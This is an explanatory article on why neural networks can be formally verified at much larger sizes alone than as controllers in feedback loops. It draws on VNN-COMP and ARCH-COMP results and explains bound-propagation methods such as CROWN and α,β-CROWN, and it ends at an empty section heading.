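# Why neural networks can be verified at far larger sizes alone than inside a control loop

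## Verifying a network alone and verifying it in a feedback loop

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a neural network does on every input in some set. Testing cannot cover every input, because inputs such as distances, speeds and pixel brightnesses are continuous, and even a very small set contains effectively infinitely many of them.

*Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) covers the field's two main branches. Open-loop verification proves facts about a single pass through a network alone, from input to output. In closed-loop verification, the network steers a physical system, such as a car or an aircraft, and the proof covers how the two behave together over time. Verifiers have proved facts about single passes through networks with over a hundred million parameters, while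 the largest controllers proved safe together with the system they steer have about a thousand neurons.

### Networks, neurons and parameters

A neuron takes inputs x₁, …, xₘ and computes σ(c₁x₁ + … + cₘxₘ + b), where the c's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed function called the activation function. A layer is a row of neurons that all take the same inputs. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) defines a feedforward network as a chain of layers in which each layer takes the outputs of the one before it as inputs. Every layer except the last is a hidden layer.

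The most important activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its graph is two straight lines meeting at a corner, and that corner makes verification hard. Without activation functions, a network would be a single linear map, and standard methods would answer most questions about it quickly.

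*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) includes a tiny network with one input, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output that always equals the input. One such network computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which gives 3 − 0 = 3 for x = 3 and 0 − 3 = −3 for x = −3.

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, the numbers that training adjusts. Papers on open-loop verification often give a network's size in parameters, while papers on controllers usually give it in neurons. The two counts can differ greatly. For example, a network with five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs has 300 hidden neurons but 13,305 parameters.

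### The open-loop question

Let N be a network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The open-loop question is whether N(x) lies in Y for all x in X. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) organise their survey, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, around this question.

The standard example is image robustness. An image classifier computes a score for each possible label and picks the label with the highest score. Suppose it correctly labels an image x₀ as the digit 7. Let X contain every image in which each pixel is within a small amount ε of its value in x₀, and let Y contain every list of scores in which 7 is the highest. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, X is a box with 784 dimensions that is very narrow in each of them. If the network maps every image in X to a list of scores in Y, no disturbance of that size can change the label of x₀, whether it comes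 from noise or from an adversary. A proof of this does not cover images outside X.

Whoever poses the question chooses ε, the allowed distance from a fixed input, and this choice greatly affects how long verification takes. When Katz and colleagues tested one network around a fixed input, the proof took 6 seconds for inputs within 0.01 of it and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for inputs within 0.1.

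### The closed loop

In a closed loop the network is a controller and the thing it steers is the plant. The state x is the list of numbers that describes the plant at a given moment, for instance the positions and speeds of two cars. In discrete time the whole arrangement is one equation:

x(k+1) = f(x(k), N(x(k)))

The network takes the state x(k) as input and outputs a control value, and the function f gives the next state. One pass through this equation is a control step.

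Real plants move continuously, so a more faithful model describes them by a differential equation, ẋ = f(x, u), where u is the control value. The controller is still digital and acts at intervals. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, which engineers call sample-and-hold. Every τ seconds the controller reads the state and computes a new control value, which stays fixed until the next reading. The plant keeps moving between readings, so the control value is based on an increasingly outdated state.

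The safety question is then whether x(t) stays outside a set B of bad states for every starting state in a set X₀ and every time t from 0 to a horizon T. A variant also requires the system to end up in a goal set. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) calls the combination a reach-avoid problem.

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical example, an adaptive cruise control benchmark. A car travelling at 30 to 30.2 metres per second follows another 79 to 100 metres ahead, and the lead car suddenly slows down. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons and acts every 0.1 seconds, so a proof over the 5-second horizon has to cover 50 control steps.

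Most methods answer such questions by computing reachable sets. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time, from any allowed starting state. In the algorithm of Kochdumper and colleagues each control step goes as follows:

1. Compute the set of control values that the network can output for states in the current reachable set.
2. Join the states and the control values into one set.
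3. Follow that set through the plant's equations for τ seconds.
4. Drop the control values, which leaves the next reachable set.

The first item is an open-loop computation, so a closed-loop proof for the cruise controller contains 50 such computations. They are harder than the image question in two ways. A person chooses only the initial input set, and the size and shape of every later one depend on what the previous step produced. There is also usually no set Y to check the intermediate outputs against. The verifier cannot stop once the outputs clear some threshold, because the next step requires a good description of all of them.

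### What a verifier can answer

Nobody has a general way to compute the exact reachable set of a nonlinear system, so tools compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the system can reach and usually some that it cannot. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe.

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds". Liu and colleagues call it complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real. Over-approximation preserves soundness but generally not completeness.

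Suppose the positions a vehicle can reach at some moment run from 1 to 2, and every position from 2.5 upwards is unsafe. A tool that computes the range 0.9 to 2.3 has proved that the vehicle is safe at that moment. A tool that computes 0.5 to 2.8 must return "unknown", because its range overlaps the unsafe region and its computation doesn't rule out that the vehicle can reach the overlap. An "unknown" may therefore result only from a loose computation, and much of the work on closed loops aims to compute tighter sets.

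To show that a system is unsafe, a tool needs an actual trajectory that ends in a bad state. For most closed-loop benchmarks, CORA, a verification tool from the Technical University of Munich, therefore simulates random runs first and attempts a proof only if none of those runs ends in a bad state.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

A computer cannot list the states in a set one by one, so every method represents sets using some family of shapes. The simplest is the box, which gives each variable a lower and an upper bound. In two dimensions, it is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. Boxes take little memory and computation, but they cannot represent any relation between variables.

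A zonotope is defined by a centre and a set of direction vectors, called generators. It contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. With centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 1) and (0, 0.2), the zonotope is a thin band rising from left to right. The smallest axis-aligned box around this band has six times its area, because the box doesn't capture that the two variables rise together.

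A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the polynomial's error. *POLAR* (2021) treats it as a higher-order extension of the interval. In an example from Schilling and colleagues, the polynomial is −0.5x² + 3x for x between −1 and 1, and the remainder runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Plotted, this is a curved band 0.2 thick whose center rises from −3.5 to 2.5. In closed-loop work, the polynomial's variables normally represent the starting state, as in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026), so the model describes where the system can be at step k as a function of where it began.

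### A true property and an unsafe loop

Even with good proofs about the controller alone, we still have to verify the closed loop, as a small example shows. If we reverse the signs in the two-neuron network above, it computes N(x) = −x. For every nonzero state x, the output has the opposite sign to x and so pushes the state back towards zero, which is a desirable open-loop property.

Suppose the same network controls two different plants, both starting at x = 1, and any state outside [−5, 5] is unsafe. In the first plant, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5·N(x(k)), the state goes 1, 0.5, 0.25 and never leaves the safe region. In the second, x(k+1) = x(k) + 3·N(x(k)), each correction overshoots zero and the state goes 1, −2, 4, −8, so the loop is safe over a horizon of two steps but unsafe over three. Since the network is the same in both loops, no property of the network alone can distinguish the safe loop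 from the unsafe one.

Another example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and one of the field's best-known test cases. It advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. An early prototype replaced a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of these networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain situations where an intruder is directly ahead. They did not present this as a proof that the aircraft avoids collisions, and left that question for further work.

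Bak and Tran (2022) studied the closed loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, advice followed exactly and at once, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, defined as a horizontal separation under 500 feet with no vertical separation, and looked for flights that began with the two aircraft out of range of each other. The search usually found one in less than a minute, and the collisions still occurred when they replayed the flights on the original networks.

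In one of these flights, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow for the turn to help. In another, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. The first flight shows that a network can satisfy a rule such as "command a turn when an intruder approaches" without preventing a collision.

### The two competitions

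Each branch has its own annual competition. VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, has run since 2020 and tests open-loop verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes each problem as a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. One problem might be a digit classifier with a single image and a value of ε. The tools run on hardware of equal cost and read networks and conditions in standard file formats. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers scheduled the seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon.

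ARCH-COMP is a friendly competition for tools that verify continuous systems and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. Its Artificial Intelligence and Neural Network Control Systems (AINNCS) category tests these tools on closed loops, and Sasaki and colleagues describe it as complementary to VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition, the eighth, had four tools and 12 benchmarks, including the cruise controller, a unicycle-like vehicle that must reach a goal, and a vertical version of aircraft collision avoidance. The organisers do not rank the tools.

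One of the four tools, immrax, solves a slightly different problem because it doesn't support sample-and-hold and treats the network as if it responded continuously. CORA has entered both competitions. A group at the University of Illinois built both α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025, and CROWN-Reach, which applies the same kind of network analysis to the closed-loop benchmarks.

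## How large the verified networks are in each case

The reports of the two competitions give the best evidence of how large a network each kind of verification can handle. Neither competition is designed to measure this, so the reported sizes need some interpretation.

### Networks verified alone

The table below gives the VNN-COMP 2025 results of α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, as Kaulen and colleagues report them. Each row is a benchmark, which is a group of related queries about one or more networks. "Violated" means the tool found an input that breaks the property.

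| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 | labelling photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 18 |
| cGAN | generating road images and estimating distance | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| Two-level lattice | none (randomly generated) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| NN4Sys | database lookup, video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 194 |
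| TinyImageNet | labelling small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 200 |
| CIFAR-100 | labelling small images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 200 |
| LinearizeNN | steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| ViT | labelling small images | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 200 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN answered every query about it. Two other tools also had success with it: nnenum, from Stony Brook University, proved 14 of the properties, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, proved 13.

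Proofs are a better measure of the gap than answered queries, because a single bad input settles a violated query, however large the network is. In a benchmark from the company Collins Aerospace, two tools answered all six queries about a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, but every answer was a counterexample. The cGAN and lattice rows also combine networks of very different sizes, so the largest ones may account for few of the proofs. VGGNet16 is a single network, so all 17 of its proofs are for a network with 138 million parameters.

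The table leaves out an apparently better result on CIFAR-100, where NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, reported 190 proofs. NNV has exact methods, but these results almost certainly come from its method based on conformal prediction, which uses sampled inputs to estimate a range that contains the output with some chosen probability. Its developers added this method for larger networks and say that it gives only probabilistic guarantees. The 190 results also can't all be right. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 queries, so at least 19 of NNV's answers conflict with a counterexample. When the organisers rescored the results with a small tolerance for rounding errors, they penalised exactly 19.

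The next edition was larger, with 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 queries (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). α,β-CROWN won again. The competition again included VGGNet16, first used in 2022, with 18 queries and a total time budget of six hours. It is still the largest network in the paper's list of sizes.

The best tools can still time out on much smaller networks. One new benchmark in 2026 came from a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, all trained to be easier to verify. The tool had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries and ran out of time on 2,994.

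### Controllers verified in a loop

Sasaki and colleagues report that no controller in the 2026 closed-loop competition has more than a thousand neurons or more than five hidden layers. The largest number of inputs is 12, and the largest number of outputs is 6.

They describe most controllers by their layers, from which we can calculate the number of parameters. The quadrotor benchmark, a drone with four rotors, has a controller with 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and 3 outputs:

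- The first hidden layer has 12 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 832 parameters.
- The second and third each have 64 × 64 weights and 64 biases, or 4,160.
- The output layer has 64 × 3 weights and 3 biases, or 195.

The total is 832 + 2 × 4,160 + 195 = 9,347. The next table applies the same calculation to every benchmark with stated layer widths. Its last column covers CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach (an open-source suite written in Julia), but not immrax, which assumes that the controller acts continuously.

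| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers | Parameters | Control steps | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 67,586 | 40 | none |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 9,347 | 50 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 8,963 | 30 | all three |
| Navigation, standard controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 30 | CORA, CROWN-Reach |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 4,610 | 30 | all three |
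| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 3,502 | 50 | all three |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 5 × 20, in each of nine networks | 1,949 each | 10 | depends on the starting climb rate |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 1,821 | 50 | all three |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight), sigmoid and tanh controllers | 4 | 3 × 20 | 961 | 10 | all three |

The remaining benchmarks include a simple airplane model and CartPole, in which the controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The airplane has 12 state variables, as many as the quadrotor, but its controller violates the required property, so the property cannot be proved. CartPole has four state variables but runs for 500 control steps, ten times as many as any other benchmark in the suite.

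Several benchmarks have more than one controller or starting condition, which brings the total to 23 instances. The tools reported these results:

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The rows have different totals because only CORA reported a result for every instance. One of CORA's 14 proofs, for CartPole, covers a smaller starting set, with each side cut to 40 percent of its length. The immrax count may be off by one because the results table lists attitude control as violated, but the accompanying text describes it as verified.

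Together, the tools proved 14 of the 23 instances for the full starting set and found violations in seven. The other two, docking and CartPole, remain open.

### The ratio between the two sides

Among the controllers with stated layer widths, the quadrotor's is the largest single network, by parameter count, with a proof covering its full starting set. VGGNet16 has about 15,000 times as many parameters. The true ratio may be smaller, because all three tools also verified a third TORA controller, a ReLU network whose layer widths the organisers don't state. Dividing the parameter counts is the simplest way to express the gap, but other reasonable ways of counting give very different results.

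The docking controller is seven times as large as the quadrotor's, and JuliaReach proved it safe after halving the range of starting velocities. If that proof counts, the ratio falls to about 2,000.

The size gap also depends on whether a controller is counted once or once per control step. The quadrotor proof covers 50 steps, and the verifier has to analyse the network again at each one. Counted this way, the controller amounts to 467,350 parameters, and VGGNet16 has only about 300 times as many.

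Which controller is largest also depends on whether size is measured in neurons or parameters. The unicycle's controller has 500 hidden neurons and the quadrotor's has 192, but the quadrotor's has almost three times as many parameters. This is because a single wide layer with few inputs and outputs needs far fewer weights than several layers that feed into one another.

The gap is large under all of these conventions, but it is hard to interpret because parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

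### Why parameter counts mislead

The largest two-level lattice network computes a maximum of minimums over 64 linear functions of two variables. Each function is defined by three numbers, so the whole network can be described with 192 numbers and 64 lists of which functions to compare. Most tools accept only ordinary fully connected networks, so James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, converted the lattices into that form. The converted networks have up to 67 million parameters, most of them zero. In 2025, five tools answered all 32 of the benchmark's queries.

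These networks also have only two inputs, each between −2 and 2. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. In both cases the verifier has to search only a few input dimensions, however large the network is.

VGGNet16 has 150,528 inputs, but a verification query may vary only a few of them. Stanley Bak, who proposed the VGGNet16 benchmark, included queries that range from changing a single pixel to changing the whole image. In a single-pixel query, at most three inputs can vary, one for each colour. The network still has 138 million parameters, but the proof covers a tiny set of images, with fewer dimensions than the quadrotor's starting set, which varies in six.

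The number of parameters also depends on the type of layer. Image networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same few weights at every position in the image. A filter of 3 by 3 pixels has ten parameters including its bias, and sliding it across an image of 28 by 28 pixels produces 676 neurons. A fully connected layer with as many neurons would need 530,660 parameters. Two networks can therefore have the same number of neurons for a verifier to handle but differ in parameters by a factor of about 50,000.

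The ViT networks are among the smallest in the first table, but they are hard to verify. They are vision transformers, which use an operation called attention to combine information from different parts of an image. They have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGGNet16, yet α,β-CROWN answered only 125 of the 200 queries about them. Part of the reason is that the benchmark's proposers deliberately kept only hard queries, removing those that a simple method could prove and those for which they could find a counterexample. But attention also involves more complicated functions than the ReLU, and Kaulen and colleagues include the benchmark partly to encourage work on them.

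ReluSplitter, a program built by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, makes a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. It replaces neurons that are always on or always off for the inputs in question with neurons that can be either. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered 78 percent of the queries in a benchmark that mixes these rewritten networks with their originals.

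Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. The test of 60,000 queries included two networks with the same architecture, both trained on the CIFAR-10 image set, one for disturbances of up to 2/255 of the brightness range and the other for up to 8/255. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1,433 of 10,000 queries for the first network and 132 for the second, even though the second had to withstand larger disturbances. The second network labelled 58 percent of undisturbed images correctly, compared with 85 percent for the first. Training for larger disturbances probably produced a simpler function, which is easier to analyse but worse at recognising images.

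### Is the gap an artefact of the benchmarks?

A sceptic could argue that the networks in the closed-loop competition are small because nobody has entered larger ones. A quadrotor's state is 12 numbers, while a photograph is 150,528, and there is little reason to train a network with millions of parameters to turn 12 numbers into three. On this view, the difference in network size comes mostly from the tasks and has little to do with the verifiers.

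The closed-loop suite used the same 12 benchmarks in 2025 and 2026, and the tools returned almost the same verdicts. The main change was that the tools got faster. JuliaReach, for instance, cut the time for its proof of one double-pendulum controller from 40 minutes to 14. Faster tools can't raise the record for network size while the controllers stay the same. Sasaki and colleagues call for harder benchmarks with larger networks.

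The record network size in open-loop verification is also partly due to the choice of benchmarks. Bak proposed VGGNet16 specifically to increase the size of the networks under analysis. So far, nobody has proposed a benchmark for that purpose in the closed-loop competition.

More effort also goes into open-loop verification. The open-loop competition, VNN-COMP, had 13 tools in 2026, while the closed-loop one had four. VNN-COMP has a standard language for writing queries, VNN-LIB, which received a major new version in 2026, and a public platform on which developers can test their tools. Both probably make it much easier to enter. The second-placed tool in 2026, vibecheck, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and entered it in every benchmark.

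Closed-loop verification has no common format like VNN-LIB. The organisers distribute the conditions to prove as plain text and the plants' equations as, for example, MATLAB functions. The teams behind CORA and JuliaReach each had to write a custom algorithm for the vertical collision avoidance benchmark, because it switches between several networks and moves in discrete time. Without a common format, tools can also more easily end up solving different problems. For example, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the single-pendulum controller correct, while immrax, which treated the controller as acting continuously, found a violation.

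I think this objection is right about the ratio of 15,000. The ratio depends on which networks people happened to enter in the two competitions, and it doesn't show that a controller with, say, 100,000 parameters is too large to verify.

The argument about what control tasks need is weaker, because some controllers take camera images as input and need larger networks. The LinearizeNN benchmark contains one that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, joined to a second network that generates the camera image from the aircraft's position and heading. The combined network has about 203,000 parameters. Several tools answered all 60 open-loop queries about whether its output stays close to a simple linear approximation. The closed-loop suite has nothing comparable, although this is a realistic control task.

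The tools have trouble even with small benchmarks, so a shortage of large ones cannot be the whole explanation. Docking and CartPole remain unsolved, which is one of the organisers' reasons for keeping the suite unchanged. JuliaReach could not prove the quadrotor benchmark for its full starting set, in which three position and three velocity variables each range from −0.4 to 0.4. It succeeded only when each ranged from −0.004 to 0.004. Narrowing all six ranges by a factor of 100 reduces the set to a trillionth of its original volume.

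CROWN-Reach is a fairly direct test of whether better network analysis would be enough. It bounds the network's outputs with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, and its developers say this part can scale to very large networks. But it verified the quadrotor benchmark only after dividing the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and it could not solve CartPole. The number of parameters in the controller is therefore unlikely to be what made these problems hard.

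The organisers, Sasaki and colleagues, attribute the difficulty of the docking benchmark to its nonlinear safety condition and describe its plant and controller as relatively simple. They suspect that CartPole is difficult because of its high frequency of control steps. If they are right, benchmarks with larger networks could raise the size record without making docking or CartPole any easier to verify. A tool might verify a controller with 100,000 parameters in a short, stable loop and still fail on a much smaller one that has to balance a pole for 500 steps.

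## Why a single query can be answered for a very large network

A ReLU is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. The hard part of verification is working out which ReLUs are on. Once we know the state of every ReLU, the network reduces to a linear function and the query becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) uses this to prove that verification takes only polynomial time when the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however large the rest of the network is.

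For a given set of inputs, many neurons are always on or always off. A verifier can replace those that are always on with linear functions and those that are always off with zero, which saves computation, as *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out. It then has to consider both states only for the unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. A small input set usually has few unstable neurons, which is the main reason verifiers can handle very large networks.

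### Bounding a network with straight lines

To find the unstable neurons, a verifier needs lower and upper bounds on every neuron's input. The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which computes each neuron's range from the ranges in the layer before. It is fast but loose. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂

z₂ = x₁ − x₂

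y = max(0, z₁) + max(0, z₂)

Both z₁ and z₂ range from −2 to 2, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic puts y between 0 and 4. But y never exceeds 2, because raising x₂ increases z₁ and decreases z₂ by the same amount. Interval arithmetic gives a looser bound because it treats the two neurons as independent.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN that keeps track of such relations. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and carries the resulting linear functions back to the input. For the example, it works as follows:

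1. Bound the input of each neuron. Here both ranges are −2 to 2.
2. Enclose each ReLU between two lines over that range. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so its formula is 0.5z + 1. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. We choose 0.
3. Substitute the upper lines into the output, which gives y ≤ (0.5z₁ + 1) + (0.5z₂ + 1).
4. Replace z₁ and z₂ with their formulas. This gives y ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels.
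5. Find the largest value of this function over the input box, which is 3, at x₁ = 1.

The lower lines give y ≥ 0 in the same way. CROWN therefore puts y between 0 and 3, which is tighter than interval arithmetic but looser than the true range of 0 to 2. This proves that y stays below 3.5, but not that it stays below 2.5.

If a neuron had a negative weight in the output, the upper bound on y would use that neuron's lower line instead. In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the inputs remain. It gets the ranges for the first step by applying the same procedure to each hidden neuron as if it were the output.

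The last step takes little computation even with a very large number of inputs. If every input can move by up to ε from a central point, the maximum of a linear function is its value at the centre plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For VGGNet16, that is one sum over 150,528 terms.

Zhang and colleagues report that CROWN took about a minute on one processor core for a network with over 10,000 neurons, whereas Reluplex, an earlier exact solver, could take several hours for one with 300. But Reluplex finds the exact distance to the nearest input that changes the network's answer, while CROWN only finds a distance within which no such input exists.

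### How much error one neuron adds

A stable neuron adds no error, because the verifier can use its exact linear function. For an unstable neuron whose input z ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). This line and the two straight parts of the ReLU's graph form a triangle. Replacing the ReLU with the whole triangle is called the triangle relaxation, where a relaxation is a simpler set that contains the true one.

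The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the upper line is at −lu/(u − l). This height is 0.5 for an input range of −1 to 1, and 0.005 for a range of −0.01 to 0.01. A neuron with a wide range also adds little error if the range extends only slightly past zero on one side. For a range of −0.01 to 1, the height is about 0.01. CROWN replaces the triangle's two lower sides with a single line, which adds some further error, but that also shrinks with the range.

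A smaller input region also makes fewer neurons unstable. In the first hidden layer, a neuron's input can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Suppose a neuron reads a 784-pixel image, each of its weights is 0.05 or −0.05, and its input for the original image is 1. If ε is 0.01, its input can change by only 0.39, so the neuron stays on, but if ε is 0.1, the input can change by 3.9 and the neuron may switch off.

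Errors in one layer widen the computed ranges in the next, so more neurons there appear unstable and add further errors. In a small region there may be no errors to pass on. In the example network, if x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, both neurons are always on and y is exactly 2x₁. CROWN then gives the true range, 0.8 to 1.2.

### Counting the unstable neurons

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) counted unstable neurons while testing an exact verifier, which adds a yes-or-no variable for each unstable neuron. The table gives averages per image. All the networks classify handwritten digits except the residual network, which classifies small colour photographs. Adversarial training uses images that an attack has altered, and certified training uses guaranteed bounds on the network's worst behaviour.

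| Network | Training | ε | ReLUs | Unstable | Share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | certified | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 1.8% | 15 s |
| Large convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 48,064 | 312 | 0.6% | 46 s |
| Small convolutional | certified | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 2.5% | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | adversarial | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 11% | 136 s |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | certified | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 60% | 312 s |
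| Fully connected, two hidden layers | adversarial | 0.1 | 400 | 55 | 14% | 3.7 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took about 20 times as long as the one with 107,496. The large convolutional network has almost 100 times as many ReLUs as the 500-neuron network, but about the same number of unstable ones.

Tjeng and colleagues found that verification time depends on how many wrong labels the bounds rule out from the start, as well as on the number of unstable neurons. This helps explain why the residual network was still fairly quick to verify even though it has the most unstable neurons. On average, the bounds ruled out about seven of the nine wrong labels for the residual network and none for the 500-neuron network.

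The bounds alone are often enough to answer the query. For at least 95 percent of the images given to the large convolutional network, the verifier never had to consider the two states of any neuron separately. For the small convolutional network with certified training, the verifier spent 3.44 of the 3.52 seconds computing bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues also isolated the effect of region size. They computed the neurons' bounds as if every pixel could take any value, and only then restricted the search to images near the original. The network and queries were the same, but the average time for the search itself rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds. ReluSplitter instead adds unstable neurons without changing the region.

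A neuron may also look unstable only because its bounds are loose. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, found that simple interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable neurons in the third layer of their digit classifiers by up to 128 percent. When they canceled terms shared by neurons that are always on, the overestimate fell to less than 37 percent.

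### Splitting the neurons that remain

If the bounds don't settle a query, the best verifiers use branch and bound. They pick an unstable neuron, consider its on and off states as separate cases, and compute new bounds for each. In the example network, suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2.5, which CROWN could not do:

- If z₁ is negative, the first neuron is off, and y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1, which is at most 2. This case is settled.
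- If z₁ is zero or more, the first neuron is on, and y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can reach 3. This case needs another split.
  - If z₂ is zero or more, y is exactly 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If z₂ is negative, y is exactly x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

The property therefore holds. Two neurons have four combinations of states, but three cases were enough because the first covered two combinations. A network with 300 unstable neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so a verifier can finish only if it settles almost all of them in large groups. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to slow the exponential growth in the number of cases.

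Splitting the input region into smaller boxes is infeasible for images, because halving the range of each pixel in a 28-by-28 image would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives this as the reason for splitting neurons instead. Splitting a neuron also removes all of its error, since the ReLU is exactly linear in each case.

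α,β-CROWN gets its name from two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten the bounds. The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. In the example, slopes of 0 gave the correct lower bound of 0 for y, but slopes of 1 would have given −2. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for good values by gradient ascent, a close relative of the method used to train networks, and stop at any point.

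The β values make use of the splits themselves. When z₁ is negative, x₁ + x₂ must be negative too, which excludes half of the input square. Plain CROWN still searches the whole square. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adds a term to the bound, here −β(x₁ + x₂) with β at least 0. The term lowers the bound at excluded points and never lowers it at permitted ones, so the result is still valid. It doesn't help in this small example, because the worst point lies on the edge of the permitted half. In larger networks it can tighten the bounds and reveal combinations of states that no input can produce.

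α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out impossible values. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both neurons output 1, but their upper lines allow 1.5 each. Requiring the two outputs to sum to at most 2 would remove that error without splitting. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool can also use an exact solver for smaller networks, of the kind that Tjeng and colleagues used.

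Older verifiers solved a linear program for every case, which is slow and hard to run on graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and colleagues proved that their method gives the same answer as the linear program when it uses the best α and β and the same bounds on the hidden neurons. It can give a better answer than the linear program if it also tightens those bounds. Its main operations are matrix multiplications, so a GPU can process many cases at once.

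On 100 queries about a small image classifier, an older verifier called BaBSR averaged 2,368 seconds and 1,021 branches per query and ran out of time on 36 percent of the queries. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and 208,018 branches and ran out of time on 3 percent. It examined roughly 1,800 branches per second, compared with 0.4 for BaBSR. The BaBSR figures came from earlier publications, so some of the difference may be due to hardware. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools in the 2025 competition had converged on this combination of bound propagation, branch and bound, and GPUs.

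### Training networks to be easy to verify

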